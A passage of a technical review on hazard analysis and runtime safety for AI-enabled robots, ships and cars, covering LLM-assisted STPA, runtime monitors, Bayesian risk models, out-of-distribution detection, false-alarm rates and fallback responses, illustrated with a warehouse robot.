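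Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave a newer model, GPT-4o, an image of the control structure along with the losses and hazards, and asked it for 50 entries at a time. An engineer then rejected the wrong ones. They report high accuracy, but their test case came from the STPA handbook, which has been public since 2018, so the model may have learned from the published answers. The share of entries an engineer accepts also doesn't measure what the model left out. A missing entry is usually worse than a wrong one in a hazard analysis, because a reviewer who could delete a wrong entry may never think of a missing one.

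*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) lists typical errors of tools that use language models for STPA. A tool may cite a safety standard that does not apply or does not exist. It may write an untestable constraint, such as "the system should be safe". It may also not record which model and instructions produced an entry, which makes the analysis hard to repeat a year later.

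Their own tool guards against some of this. For every command, it creates four empty slots, one for each way the command can be unsafe, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. The model therefore can't skip a combination, though it can still fill a slot badly. If automatic checks find errors such as vague wording or unverified standards, the tool blocks the finished report until an engineer corrects them or justifies an override in writing.

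The tool also gives the model 21 written principles, such as not inventing facts. On 20 test prompts designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, the principles raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, while general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference. This test measured how the model behaved when provoked, not whether it finds the right hazards. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The count alone is a poor measure of quality, because a longer list may divide the same problems more finely.

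An early version of their tool compared two models' analyses by the identifiers of their entries and reported 100% disagreement, even where the models had only used different names for the same controller. Matching by shared words did better, but for most kinds of entry it still found 43 to 61 percentage points fewer matches than a comparison by meaning. A company that had a language model redo its whole STPA after a change would face the same problem. Much of the apparent difference from the old analysis could be new wording, which would make it hard to pick out the few entries that the change affected.

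It therefore seems safer to give the model the existing analysis and a narrow task. An engineer could ask it which entries depend on the colour of the light, compare the answer with the recorded links, and closely check every entry that appears in only one list. They could also ask for other ways the light might mislead the camera, such as flicker or glare from a wet floor. A wrong suggestion then wastes a few minutes, and the team still has the old analysis if the model misses something.

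## Monitoring known hazards and re-estimating risk during operation

A building manager can use a monthly colour reading to decide whether to replace some lamps, but a robot needs a risk estimate that changes with its circumstances to determine how fast it can safely drive at a given moment. Engineers have developed several ways to calculate such an estimate.

In all of these methods, people list the hazards before the system enters service. Software then uses data from operation to work out which of those hazards are close or have become more likely, but it doesn't add new ones. The methods are still useful because a system can become much more dangerous without any new hazard. For example, the new lamps only made the warehouse robot more likely to drive at speed near a person it had failed to recognise, a hazard its analysts already knew about.

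### Monitors derived from loss scenarios

A runtime monitor is a program that reads a system's data during operation and raises an alarm when the data break a stated rule. Most tools for building monitors help engineers write rules precisely but not decide which rules they need. In *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022) derive the rules from the loss scenarios of an STPA and try this on a simulated car with automatic emergency braking.

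The car's braking controller uses radar and a camera to estimate the distance to the most important object ahead and how fast the gap is closing. It warns the driver, then brakes partially in two stages, and finally brakes fully. It also sends the speed controller a status number, which is 0 when the system is not braking and 1, 2 or 3 when it is. The speed controller should release the throttle when the system is braking.

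The car would be in danger if it braked and accelerated at the same time. Gautham and colleagues describe three ways this could happen and derive a rule from each.

| Cause | Rule | Place of the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The speed controller ignores the status | If the status is 1, 2 or 3, the throttle is off | Speed controller |
| The status arrives late | Successive messages arrive within a set time of each other | The car's internal network |
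| The braking controller brakes but leaves the status at 0 | If braking exceeds a set level, the status is not 0 | Braking controller |

One experiment simulated the fault in the last row. The gap to the object ahead shrank to 1.9 m, below the safe minimum of 2.4 m. The monitor at the braking controller raised an alarm well before that. The other two monitors raised no alarm because nothing had broken their rules. The messages arrived on time, and a speed controller that receives a 0 is allowed to keep the throttle on. A single monitor at the speed controller, where the dangerous command originates, would therefore have missed the fault.

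In another experiment, a malicious device flooded the car's network with messages, which delayed distance and speed data to the braking controller. The network monitor detected the attack first. A monitor at the braking controller detected it later, using the rule that the car must be slowing down if it would otherwise hit something before it could stop. Monitors at several levels can back each other up, but the one nearest the cause leaves the most time to respond.

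Gautham and colleagues tested the monitors with the same kinds of fault they had used to derive the monitors' rules. Their results show that the monitors can catch foreseen causes of hazards in a simulation, but not what share of real hazards the monitors would catch or how often they would raise false alarms. Gautham and colleagues also describe monitors for sensor data, the type that matters most for AI perception, but report no case in which one detected a problem.

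The warehouse robot could use such a data monitor. In one of Negri's scenarios, the sensor that measures the robot's rotation drifts by 0.8 degrees per second, and no software compares its readings with the laser scanner's. After ten seconds, the headings from the two sensors would differ by 8 degrees, so a simple comparison would soon reveal the fault. A network monitor could detect the delays that come with a larger fleet.

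The hazard involving yellow vests is harder to monitor. No monitor can check the rule "the network reports every person", because checking it requires knowing where the people are. Engineers can check a substitute, such as "if the scanner measures an object within braking distance, a stop command follows". This check would reveal a missing stop whatever its cause, but only once the person was close.

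### Risk models fed with live data

A risk model gives a probability, so a system can respond in proportion to the risk, whereas a monitor only detects whether a rule has been broken. Many risk models are Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of uncertain facts with arrows running from causes to effects. Each fact has a table giving its probability for each combination of its causes. When software enters an observed fact, such as rain, it can recalculate the probabilities of the others.

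Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, built a Bayesian network for a self-parking car that relies on a neural network to detect pedestrians. They started from the car industry's usual hazard analysis and a fault tree rather than from STPA. From these, they identified conditions that could lead to a collision, including fog, poor light, a wet road and high speed. They turned each event in the fault tree into a node of the Bayesian network, and each logical gate into a table of probabilities. Experts supply the initial probabilities, which engineers can refine with simulation data.

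Other parts of the model describe how well the training data cover the relevant scenarios, how thoroughly engineers have tested the detector, and how uncertain its output is. The software measures this uncertainty by running the detector several times with random parts switched off and comparing the outputs. During operation, the car enters the current weather, light, road type and speed into the model, which returns a confidence score.

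Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated this in the driving simulator CARLA, recalculating the score as a script changed the weather. They do not report whether the detector made more errors when the score was low, which an operator would most need to know. The model also multiplies probabilities when a hazard requires two conditions together. This is correct only if the conditions are independent, which fog and a low sun often are not.

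They also had software learn the limits of the ODD from simulated drives, and some of the learned rules look wrong. One rule places any car faster than about 44 km/h outside the ODD. Another, under otherwise identical conditions, places a car faster than about 57 km/h inside it if the rain is light. If the fog figures are visibility in metres, as in their list of conditions, a fast car in heavy rain is inside the ODD when visibility is below 2.6 km and outside it when visibility is better. These oddities are probably accidents of the simulated data. An engineer could spot them in a short list of rules, but less easily in a large network of probabilities.

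### Estimating performance separately for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, replace most of the expert judgement with counts. They divide the ODD into situations, such as "clear, daytime" or "fog, dawn or dusk", and record how often an AI component succeeds and fails in each. With s successes in n cases, their usual estimate of the success rate is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The added numbers pull the estimate towards one half when there are few cases and make almost no difference when there are thousands. If the software cannot determine which situation applies, it divides the case between the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, if a failure occurs when the software puts the probability of fog at 80%, it adds 0.8 to the failure count for fog and 0.2 to the count for clear weather.

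Herd and colleagues applied this to a neural network that detects people in a public collection of driving images. Overall, it found 16,101 of 24,650 people, or 65%. The rate was also 65% in clear daylight, but 58% on rainy nights. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found 5 of 22 people, which gives an estimate of 25%. The overall rate alone would give a company no reason to keep its cars off the road in fog.

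If the 22 fog cases are independent, the true rate in fog could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 44%. Herd and colleagues treat this uncertainty as useful information because it shows engineers where to collect more data, or restrict the system until they have it. Their method gives the same overall rate as pooling all the cases, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty, because it accounts for how little is known about the rare situations.

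Estimates for rare situations are also sensitive to labelling errors. The collection contains 4,242 people in clear daylight. If software mislabelled 1% of them as being in fog at dawn or dusk, the estimate for fog would rise from 25% to about 51%, because these 42 easier cases would outnumber the 22 real ones. Herd and colleagues found the same tendency when they deliberately moved cases from one situation to another.

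Defining situations in more detail would help, but ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 situations, most of which would have few cases or none. The images in this test also came with labels, which a warehouse robot's scans lack.

### Steering a ship by estimated risk

Researchers in Norway have gone furthest in letting a risk model influence what a vehicle does. Autonomous ships have little accident history. According to *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), STPA and Bayesian networks suit them because neither requires large historical datasets.

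Work led by Ingrid Utne at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology combines the two. In outline, the hazards and unsafe control actions from STPA become events in the network, and the conditions that make those events more likely come from the loss scenarios. Engineers then link these conditions to onboard measurements. For the warehouse robot, "stop not given" could be an event, with the colour of the light, the scanner's signal and the number of people nearby as conditions that affect it.

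Gezer, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Informed Path Planning*, use a network that develops earlier ones from this line of research. Their software plans a ship's route as follows:

1. It proposes short straight legs across the water and selects points along each leg.
2. For each point, it works out the depth, the distance to shore and where other vessels will be when the ship arrives.
3. The network returns the probability of five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for a collision and for running aground.
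4. The software weights these levels 0, 4, 16, 64 and 256, and combines the results into a risk index between 0 and 1.
5. It rejects any leg on which the index exceeds 0.15 at one of the points. From the remaining legs, it looks for a route that keeps distance, accumulated risk and sharp turns low.

The limit in the last step prevents a long safe stretch from offsetting a short dangerous one. In a simulated entry into the harbour of Kristiansund, the software repeatedly changed the route as another vessel moved.

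The limit of 0.15 is hard to interpret because Gezer and colleagues set the probabilities by expert judgement and did not calibrate them against accident data. The index can therefore show which of two places or routes is safer, but not how much risk 0.15 represents. A fixed limit needs that calibration because it is supposed to separate acceptable from unacceptable risk. Taken literally, a limit of 0.15 would let the software accept a 15% chance of a catastrophic collision, since a catastrophe has the maximum weight, but Gezer and colleagues don't intend this.

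The model also assumes that other vessels keep their course and speed while the software plans. If several vessels come close, it includes only the one that will pass nearest, so it could underestimate the risk when together they leave the ship no room to turn. Similarly, an analysis of a single robot leaves out the risk from other robots crowding an aisle.

### A worked example for the warehouse robot

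A single measurement can change a speed limit, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the robot has a sensor for the colour of the light that is right 90% of the time. Before it takes a reading, the company puts the probability of changed light at 10%. The error rates, 1.8% and 8.3%, come from Negri's lighting scenario and are treated here as the chance of failing to recognise a person.

Before the reading, the expected error rate is:

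0.90 × 1.8% + 0.10 × 8.3% = 2.45%

The sensor then gives a warning. It warns correctly in 9% of all cases (0.10 × 0.90) and falsely in another 9% (0.90 × 0.10), so the probability that the light has really changed is:

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 50%

The expected error rate rises to:

0.50 × 1.8% + 0.50 × 8.3% = 5.05%

To turn this into a speed limit, the company has to decide how much risk it will accept. The energy of a collision grows with the square of the robot's speed. One possible rule is therefore to keep the error rate multiplied by the square of the speed no higher than it was at 2.0 m/s before the warning. The new limit is then:

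2.0 × √(2.45 / 5.05) ≈ 1.4 m/s

However, the true error rate is either 1.8%, if the warning is false, or 8.3%, if it is correct, and never 5.05%. At 8.3%, the same rule gives a limit of about 1.1 m/s, so a cap of 1.0 m/s covers both cases. A few coarse speed steps can therefore be safer than a precise formula, because they leave room for errors in the probabilities.

The sensor would give warnings 18% of the time, and half of them would be false, so the robot would drive slowly for no reason 9% of the time. In another 1% of cases, the light would have changed without a warning, and the robot would continue at full speed with an error rate of 8.3%. A better sensor would reduce both problems. Taking more readings from the same sensor might not, because a badly calibrated sensor repeats the same error.

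### When components join or leave

A risk model describes a particular set of components, so it can become wrong when one is added or removed. Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp proposed conditional safety certificates in the early 2010s to address this problem. Engineers give each component a certificate that specifies what the component guarantees if other components meet certain conditions. They complete the safety argument for each certificate before service, so software only has to check at runtime which conditions are met.

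Suppose a warehouse installs ceiling cameras at blind corners. The robot's certificate allows it to take a corner at 1.5 m/s if another component reports people there within 200 milliseconds, and at 0.5 m/s otherwise. A camera's certificate guarantees a report within 150 milliseconds if its lens has passed that day's check. The software compares the two certificates and allows 1.5 m/s. If the lens fails the check, the camera's guarantee lapses and the robot slows to 0.5 m/s at that corner without anyone repeating the analysis. This is a Type II adaptation in Diemert and Weber's classification, because each speed is safe only under stated conditions.

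Two certificates can appear compatible when they are not. For example, the camera's supplier may have tested it only with people who were standing, while the robot's certificate relies on the camera to report anyone, standing or not. Certificates can also miss effects that arise only when many components operate together. Fifty robots could each hold a valid certificate and still slow one another down, unless the certificates included fleet size as a condition.

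Herd and colleagues use a similar idea. For example, a perception component could guarantee a certain detection rate in clear weather, and a route planner could rely on that guarantee. So far they have tested this only on individual components, leaving combinations for later work.

Software can also recalculate the whole risk model after a change. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for a drone. Safety experts first write a fault tree by hand for a hazard such as the drone hitting a person. When the drone's components change, a tool lists the installed software, searches a public database for known security flaws, and extends the tree with the ways an attacker could exploit them. For that hazard, the tree grew from 33 nodes to 1,845. Other software then calculates the average time until the hazard occurs.

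Pekaric and colleagues advise using this figure only to compare configurations, because the underlying probabilities are very uncertain. At one point they mistakenly describe a fall in the average time as an improvement, so a planner programmed to follow that sentence would choose the more dangerous configuration.

Seven safety researchers also assessed the tool. Six considered it relevant, but only one rated it applicable overall, and the rest were neutral. One participant was sceptical of relying on the calculated figures because many successful attacks are never recorded.

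### The robot's supervisor

Negri's proposal adds a runtime safety supervisor between the human operator and the robot's navigation controller. It has three parts:

- The monitor looks for drift, delays, worn sensors and unfamiliar inputs.
- The state predictor runs a virtual model of the robot forward in time to estimate the risk a few moments ahead.
- The decision engine chooses a response and sends it to the navigation controller, which has to acknowledge it.

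Suppose dust weakens the laser scanner's signal. The monitor detects this, and the predictor estimates whether the robot could still stop in time if someone stepped out of the next aisle. The decision engine then limits the speed to 0.5 m/s, a step Negri requires within two seconds. The operator sees the change on a live display instead of finding it later in a log.

The baseline has only two settings, normal running and an emergency stop, and the supervisor adds responses between them. Negri mentions three kinds of response in one place and four levels in another, but doesn't define the steps. The version below is illustrative, except for the 0.5 m/s limit.

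| Example of a trigger | Response | Hazard the response can create |
|---|---|---|
| Expected error rate above 4% | Limit of 1.0 m/s | Faster robots close up behind the slow one |
| Expected error rate above 7%, or a weak scanner signal | Limit of 0.5 m/s; avoid aisles with pickers | Detours crowd other aisles |
| Two sensors disagree about the robot's position | Crawl to the nearest parking bay | The robot moves without knowing exactly where it is |
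| An object within braking distance, or no perception data | Emergency stop | The load shifts, or the robot blocks an exit |

The warning in the worked example would trigger the mildest response, which seems reasonable because the warning is as likely to be false as true. Negri's stricter limit would apply once the monitor had confirmed the drift.

The last column shows why the responses need their own hazard analysis. The supervisor is a new controller, and its commands can be unsafe in the same four ways as any other controller's. For example, it could limit the speed too late or lift the limit while the scanner is still dusty. It could also conflict with an operator who overrides it by hand. Negri derived his nine unsafe control actions from the baseline design, which has no supervisor, so none of them covers these cases. He does set a target for how rarely an intervention may cause a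 new hazard, but engineers can't tell from that target which hazards to look for.

Frequent switching between levels could also be a hazard, because pickers would find it hard to predict the robot's behaviour. If the light sensor took a reading every minute in unchanged light, it would give a false warning about every ten minutes. Each time, the robot would slow down and then speed up again a minute later. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence for lifting a limit than for imposing one. For example, the decision engine could impose a limit after one warning but lift it only after several clear readings in a row, or after someone has checked the lamps.

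### Stale estimates and late warnings

Estimates based on accumulated data tend to lag behind a change. Suppose the company has checked 10,000 of a robot's judgements and found 1.8% of them wrong. The lamps then change, and 8.3% of the next 1,000 are wrong. An estimate that weights all 11,000 cases equally would rise only to 2.4%. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this weakness and suggest giving older evidence less weight.

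If the company used only the latest 1,000 cases, it would get the correct figure of 8.3% but lose most of what it knew about rare conditions. In the collection of driving images, fog at dawn or dusk accounted for fewer than one case in a thousand. It would therefore be better for the company to keep the latest cases for each situation separately, and to discard all the affected data when engineers know that something has changed, such as the lamps or the network.

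Probabilities that experts set by hand can become outdated too. In the worked example, the company assumed a 10% chance of changed light. If a maintenance crew had since replaced half the lamps, the correct probability would be 50%, and a warning should raise the expected error rate to 7.65%. The software would still calculate 5.05% and choose the milder response. The monthly check of the lamps should therefore also update this probability.

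A correct estimate can also arrive too late. A complete run of the tool for the drone takes about 15 minutes, most of it spent searching the database and listing the installed software. A warehouse robot at full speed would travel 1.7 km in that time. The tool is fast enough to assess a software update before the robot leaves its bay, but too slow to reassess risk when a person steps into an aisle.

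Gezer and colleagues account for timing by measuring how long one risk calculation takes and working out how many the planner can complete before it needs a new route. The number of calculations grows with the square of the number of points on the map, so a map with twice as many points takes about four times as long. Beyond a certain level of detail, the plan would be more precise but out of date by the time the ship followed it.

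For the fastest hazards, it therefore seems best to have a simple rule trigger the brakes directly and to use the slower risk estimates to decide how fast the robot may approach them. The rule "stop if the scanner measures anything within braking distance" needs no probabilities. The risk model can lower the robot's speed in advance, which shortens the distance it needs to stop.

### Blind spots that monitors share with the AI

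A monitor is of little use if it depends on the same information as the component it checks. In the experiment with the car, the monitor at the speed controller raised no alarm because the status it received was wrong. The robot's state predictor could fail in the same way. If it relies on the perception network for information about the surroundings and the network misses a person, every prediction will omit that person and the estimated risk will be too low.

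Confidence scores have a similar problem, because the network misclassifies people in yellow vests with high confidence and a monitor triggered by low confidence would not react. Running the network several times with parts switched off may not help either if all the versions learned from the same images and make the same mistake.

Negri also wants the monitor to show the operator in real time what share of hazards the robot detects. Because the robot cannot count the hazards it misses, the monitor can only estimate this share indirectly. It could count how often the laser scanner measures an object where the network reports nothing, but that count would still leave out people the network misclassified.

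Adding a second network reduces the number of missed people only to the extent that its errors differ from the first network's. If each network misses 2% of people independently, both will miss the same person in 0.04% of cases. If they always miss the same people, the figure stays at 2%, fifty times as high. Two networks trained on the same images will probably fall between these extremes. A laser scanner that only measures distances is a more independent check, but it shares the camera's position on the robot, so another robot passing by can block both.

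Engineers can measure the overlap between the network's misses and the monitor's instead of assuming it. In the staged tests with a dummy, they can record whether each system detected it. If the network misses the dummy on 2% of passes, a thousand passes would give about 20 misses, and the engineers could count how many times the monitor detected the dummy on those passes.

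## Responding to situations nobody analysed

Suppose the warehouse robot is carrying a shelving pod when a strip of torn plastic wrap on the pod catches on a rack. None of Negri's nine scenarios mentions plastic wrap, so a monitor derived from them would not check for it. The robot's data could still show a problem. Its motors draw more current than usual, it falls behind schedule, and its camera records loose plastic close to a wheel. Engineers have methods that use each of these signs to raise an alarm about a hazard nobody listed.

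### Inputs unlike the training data

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it differs markedly from a model's training data. An OOD detector learns what ordinary data look like and scores how unusual each new input is. It needs no examples of hazards, so it could react to the motor current without any information about plastic.

In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) tested a detector of this kind on a humanoid robot. A neural network learned from simulations how the robot's joint and motion readings normally behave. Fifty times a second, it estimates how likely the latest readings are. The software raises an alarm if a single reading, or the average over all of them, is much less likely than anything it recorded during three normal runs of one minute each.

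The researchers disturbed the robot in 63 runs, for example with pushes, collisions, extra weight or motor failures. The detector, combined with a simple check for readings outside their normal range, caught 56 of these runs and raised one false alarm in 15 normal runs. Three older detectors each caught fewer than 30% of the disturbed runs.

Fifteen normal runs are too few to establish the false alarm rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 32%. No normal run lasted longer than ten minutes, so the runs produced one false alarm in a total of at most two and a half hours. At that rate, a robot working around the clock would raise about ten or more false alarms a day.

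Detection also takes time. The humanoid's detector needs only 1.6 milliseconds to process a set of readings, but a disturbance may have to build up before the readings become unusual enough to detect. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) measured this delay for software that predicts the paths of other vehicles. The detector took 8.2 time steps to detect a change in the prediction errors when it had full information about how they would change, and 12.4 without that information. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) reports a newer detector that cuts the delay by 15 to 35% on three driving datasets, compared with the best earlier method of its type.

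A more basic difficulty is that unusual inputs are often harmless and familiar ones can be dangerous. A visitor in a raincoat may look unlike anything in the training data but pose no danger, while a picker in ordinary clothes looks normal even when stepping in front of the robot. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested how well out-of-distribution (OOD) scores detect a robot's task failures. The scores' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of failures and successes classified correctly, ranged from about 0.53 to 0.78, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

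An OOD detector might help with the yellow vests, because it compares the image with the training data and doesn't rely on the perception network's confidence. But a vest fills only a small part of a warehouse image, so the score might hardly change. The humanoid's detector would not help, because it uses only joint and motion readings and could not register a person before contact.

Calibration can also hide a slow change. Munn and colleagues calibrate their detector on short runs of the real robot so that it ignores constant differences from the simulation. If a warehouse company recalibrated a camera-based detector every month, the detector would learn to treat the new lamps as normal.

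### Departures from a model of normal operation

Software can also look for departures from Harel's definition of correct operation, which specifies the permitted tasks, their timing, the resources they need and the expected state of each component in each operating scenario. The software treats a late step, a forbidden change of task or a mismatch between two components as an exception. In the snagged pod example, the scenario "carry a pod to a picking station" might include an arrival time and a range for the motor current. The robot would violate both, so the software would detect an exception even though nobody had anticipated the plastic wrap.

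Harel's claim that this reveals even unforeseen exceptions is true only if the model has a term for what has changed and a sensor shows the change. The robot's camera registers the colour of the new lamps, but if the scenario specifies only brightness, the software has nothing to compare the colour with. A person in a yellow vest would not cause an exception either, because the world state does not include people.

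Designers could solve the lamp problem by adding colour to the model. For the vests they would need another source of information, such as a sensor that detects body heat. Harel accepts that the framework does not solve defective sensors, but the limitation is wider, because the robot's sensors work properly in the vest case.

A departure can be invisible at first, as in automatic insulin delivery. A pump gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes based on readings from a glucose sensor, but users have to announce their meals to get the extra dose they need. If somebody eats without announcing it, no sensor detects the food, and the pump's software can only infer the meal later from how glucose changes in relation to insulin.

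Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security*, present this as a case of "unknown unknowns". However, they trained their detector on recorded snacks from five patients, with 7 to 18 snacks per patient. The detector therefore looks for one departure they had already named, and its training would not prepare it for others, such as a blocked tube.

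The designers also have to decide how strict the model should be. People often work in ways the plan doesn't mention, such as swapping stations or leaving a trolley in an aisle for a minute. A strict model would flag all of this, but loosening it would let some hazards pass as normal.

### Asking a language model what could go wrong

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, can describe a hazard. Given the image of the snagged pod, it might answer that the plastic could wrap around a wheel or trip someone. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model to guide a robot that handles objects. The model receives an image and the robot's task, and rejects the task if it could cause irreversible harm. Otherwise, it lists pairs of objects and the positions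 they must not take relative to each other, such as a cup of water above a laptop. Other software turns these pairs into zones that the robot avoids.

Such answers can take too long. *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) reports 88 measured delays on a small mobile robot, ranging from 6 to 51 seconds and averaging 20. The slower answers typically arrived after the robot had acted. At full speed, the warehouse robot would travel 40 m in 20 seconds. In the same work, 73% of the people questioned said the detection helped them feel safer. This feeling of safety could become a hazard if they relied on warnings that came too late.

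Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, reduce the delay by doing the slow part in advance:

1. A language model receives a description of the site, with an image if possible, and lists about ten general kinds of danger, such as "near human" or "high temperature".
2. Other software converts these phrases, and descriptions of scenes known to be safe, into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning.
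3. During operation, an object detector lists what is nearby, and the software converts this list in the same way.
4. If the result is much closer to one of the dangers than the safe scenes were, the robot treats the area as unsafe.

The check in the last two steps takes about 11 milliseconds, while asking a language model for the list of dangers takes 4 to 16 seconds. Ganai and colleagues tested the method with a four-legged robot in a room under construction. The method could distinguish a ladder, which was safe, from a person on a ladder, which was not. They also gave the scene descriptions directly to language models and asked whether each scene was safe.

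| Method | Unsafe scenes detected | Safe scenes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared list, best of three conversion models | 82% | 2% |
| Prepared list, other two conversion models | 51% and 59% | 18% and 13% |
| Direct question to o3-mini | 95% | 20% |
| Direct question to o4-mini | 100% | 30% |
| Direct question to GPT-4o | 89% | 60% |

The prepared list gave far fewer false alarms but missed more dangers. Its best result also depended on a choice of conversion model that engineers could not have made in advance. The model that did best in this room did worst of the three on invented scenes for a boat, so a company would have to test several at its own site. Current language models would probably do better than the old ones in these tests, but the method would still depend on the object detector. If the detector has no label for plastic wrap, the scene description will not include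 it.

A model can also judge a situation better from video than from a single image. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that models from 2024 raised many false alarms when given a single image and far fewer when given video. Together, the models and a check on whether the robot's successive actions were consistent detected every failure in the tests, with 13% false alarms.

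A vision-language model still makes errors when it is used as a safety check. *HazardArena* (2026) tested one on pairs of matching scenes, one safe and one unsafe, and found that the safety check had the same blind spots as the model. *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (2026) examined 1,600 diagnoses that language models wrote about sensor and network data. In 20 of them, the model rated the problem's severity as low or medium although a separate anomaly score was high. The paper proposes escalating such cases automatically.

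Harel suggests using language models to explain anomalies at runtime without giving them authority over the system, because they can produce convincing but false explanations. A practical version would let the model's answer make the robot more cautious but never cancel an alarm from another source.

### Why most alarms are false

Detection rates like these can give a false impression of how useful an alarm is, because dangerous moments are rare in normal work. Suppose 1 camera frame in 10,000 shows a dangerous situation, and a detector catches 95% of these frames but also raises an alarm on 5% of the safe ones. In a million frames, 100 are dangerous and the detector catches 95 of them. The other 999,900 frames produce 49,995 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is:

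95 / (95 + 49,995) ≈ 0.19%

Only about one alarm in 530 is real. At 30 frames per second and a 5% false alarm rate, the robot would get three false alarms every two seconds. If each one triggered an automatic stop, the robot would hardly move. If the alarms went to an operator instead, 40 robots would send 60 a second. Even if software passed on only one alarm in a thousand, the operator would get three or four a minute, and if nearly all of these were false, would have good reason to start dismissing them. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

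When a test contains many dangerous cases, its results don't show what share of alarms would be false if such cases were rare. In the trial with the humanoid, 56 of the 57 alarms were real, but the researchers had disturbed 81% of the runs. If only one run in 10,000 were disturbed and the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, about 0.13% of the alarms would be real.

A common way to reduce false alarms is to wait until several frames in a row trigger the detector. If errors in successive frames were independent, requiring three in a row would reduce the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.0125%. The detector would still catch 86% of the dangers that lasted three frames, and about 41% of its alarms would be real. Waiting for two more frames takes 67 milliseconds, or 13 cm of travel at full speed. But a reflection that triggers the detector in one frame will probably still be there in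 the next, so the actual improvement would be much smaller.

Even a correct alarm may not be worth acting on. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, studied this with simulated robots that moved objects. They saved the state of the simulation at short intervals and restored each saved state to compare what happened if the robot carried on or tried to recover. They also calculated the cost of stopping and starting again. For a perfect detector that recognises every failing attempt at the outset, the highest false alarm rate at which stopping still pays is:

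f = [p / (1 − p)] × S / R

Here p is the share of attempts that fail, S is the loss avoided by ending a failing attempt at once, and R is the loss from an unnecessary stop, including the new attempt. The result, f, is the highest acceptable rate of false alarms among successful attempts. For one of the robot controllers, p was 13.7%, S was about 0.23 and R about 1.30 in units of one reset, so f was about 2.8%. Across the main tests f ranged from 2.0 to 3.3%, but a real monitor raised false alarms in about 7% of successful attempts. If only one attempt in 10,000 failed, the limit would be about one false alarm in 50,000 successful attempts.

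These losses include only time and resets, and every failure in the simulation was a task that ran out of time. An injury is much worse than a lost minute, so a warehouse company should accept more false alarms than this when a person may be in danger. It can also reduce the loss from each false alarm by choosing a milder response. In the simulation, replacing the full stop with a short recovery routine reduced the extra losses from acting on alarms by a factor of 3 to 13. Even then, no monitor did clearly better in the main tests than never intervening.

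### Stop, slow down, hand over or continue with restrictions

When the robot does not know what is wrong, slowing down is often a good first response because it gives slower methods time to work. In the tests with sensor data, two language models took 4.5 and 14.4 seconds to answer. In 4.5 seconds, the robot travels 9 m at full speed but only 2.3 m at 0.5 m/s. A fast OOD detector could therefore trigger the lower speed, and a vision-language model could then examine the scene. If something is already within braking distance, the robot has to stop without waiting for either. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes the same dilemma, in which the time spent on a diagnosis can cause the collision it was meant to prevent.

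Stopping is safe only if the robot can safely remain where it stops. A drone falls if its motors stop in the air, and a boat drifts without power. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's stationary cars obstructed an ambulance. A warehouse robot that stops in front of a fire exit becomes a hazard if a fire starts.

Handing over to a person takes time too. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments on inland vessels in which people could need more than 20 seconds to take control, even in simple situations. On merchant ships, crew members may need minutes to reach the controls and understand what is happening. In another experiment, operators did worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one. The vessel therefore needs something safe to do until a person is ready.

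Christensen and colleagues designed a system to control a vessel after an alert, until the operator takes over with a joystick or the alert clears. Software marks up to 15 short, straight paths over open water on the camera image. A vision-language model then chooses a path for the vessel to follow at one knot, or has it hold its position. The model can interpret things that a map of obstacles leaves out, such as a flag that warns of divers underwater. Because the model can only choose from the marked paths, a strange answer cannot send the vessel ashore, provided the software has identified the water correctly.

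The tests used 40 harbour scenes, half of them edited with AI to add fires or warning signs. Models that answered in under ten seconds scored nearly as well as slower ones on scene understanding. In the scenes with fires, the chosen paths took the vessel further from the fire than simple rules such as "keep course" did. The whole sequence also ran on a real vessel. The evidence is limited to a sheltered harbour and one camera. The system makes only one choice per alert, so the operator has to react if another boat moves into the chosen path.

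Once the immediate danger has passed, the robot may be able to recover and continue. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a procedure in which the robot pauses, collects new sensor data and makes at most three attempts to correct the problem, giving up if it cannot verify a required condition. Returning the robot to an earlier position does not restore its surroundings. If the warehouse robot backed away from the rack, the plastic would still be hanging from the pod, perhaps with a damaged shelf behind it.

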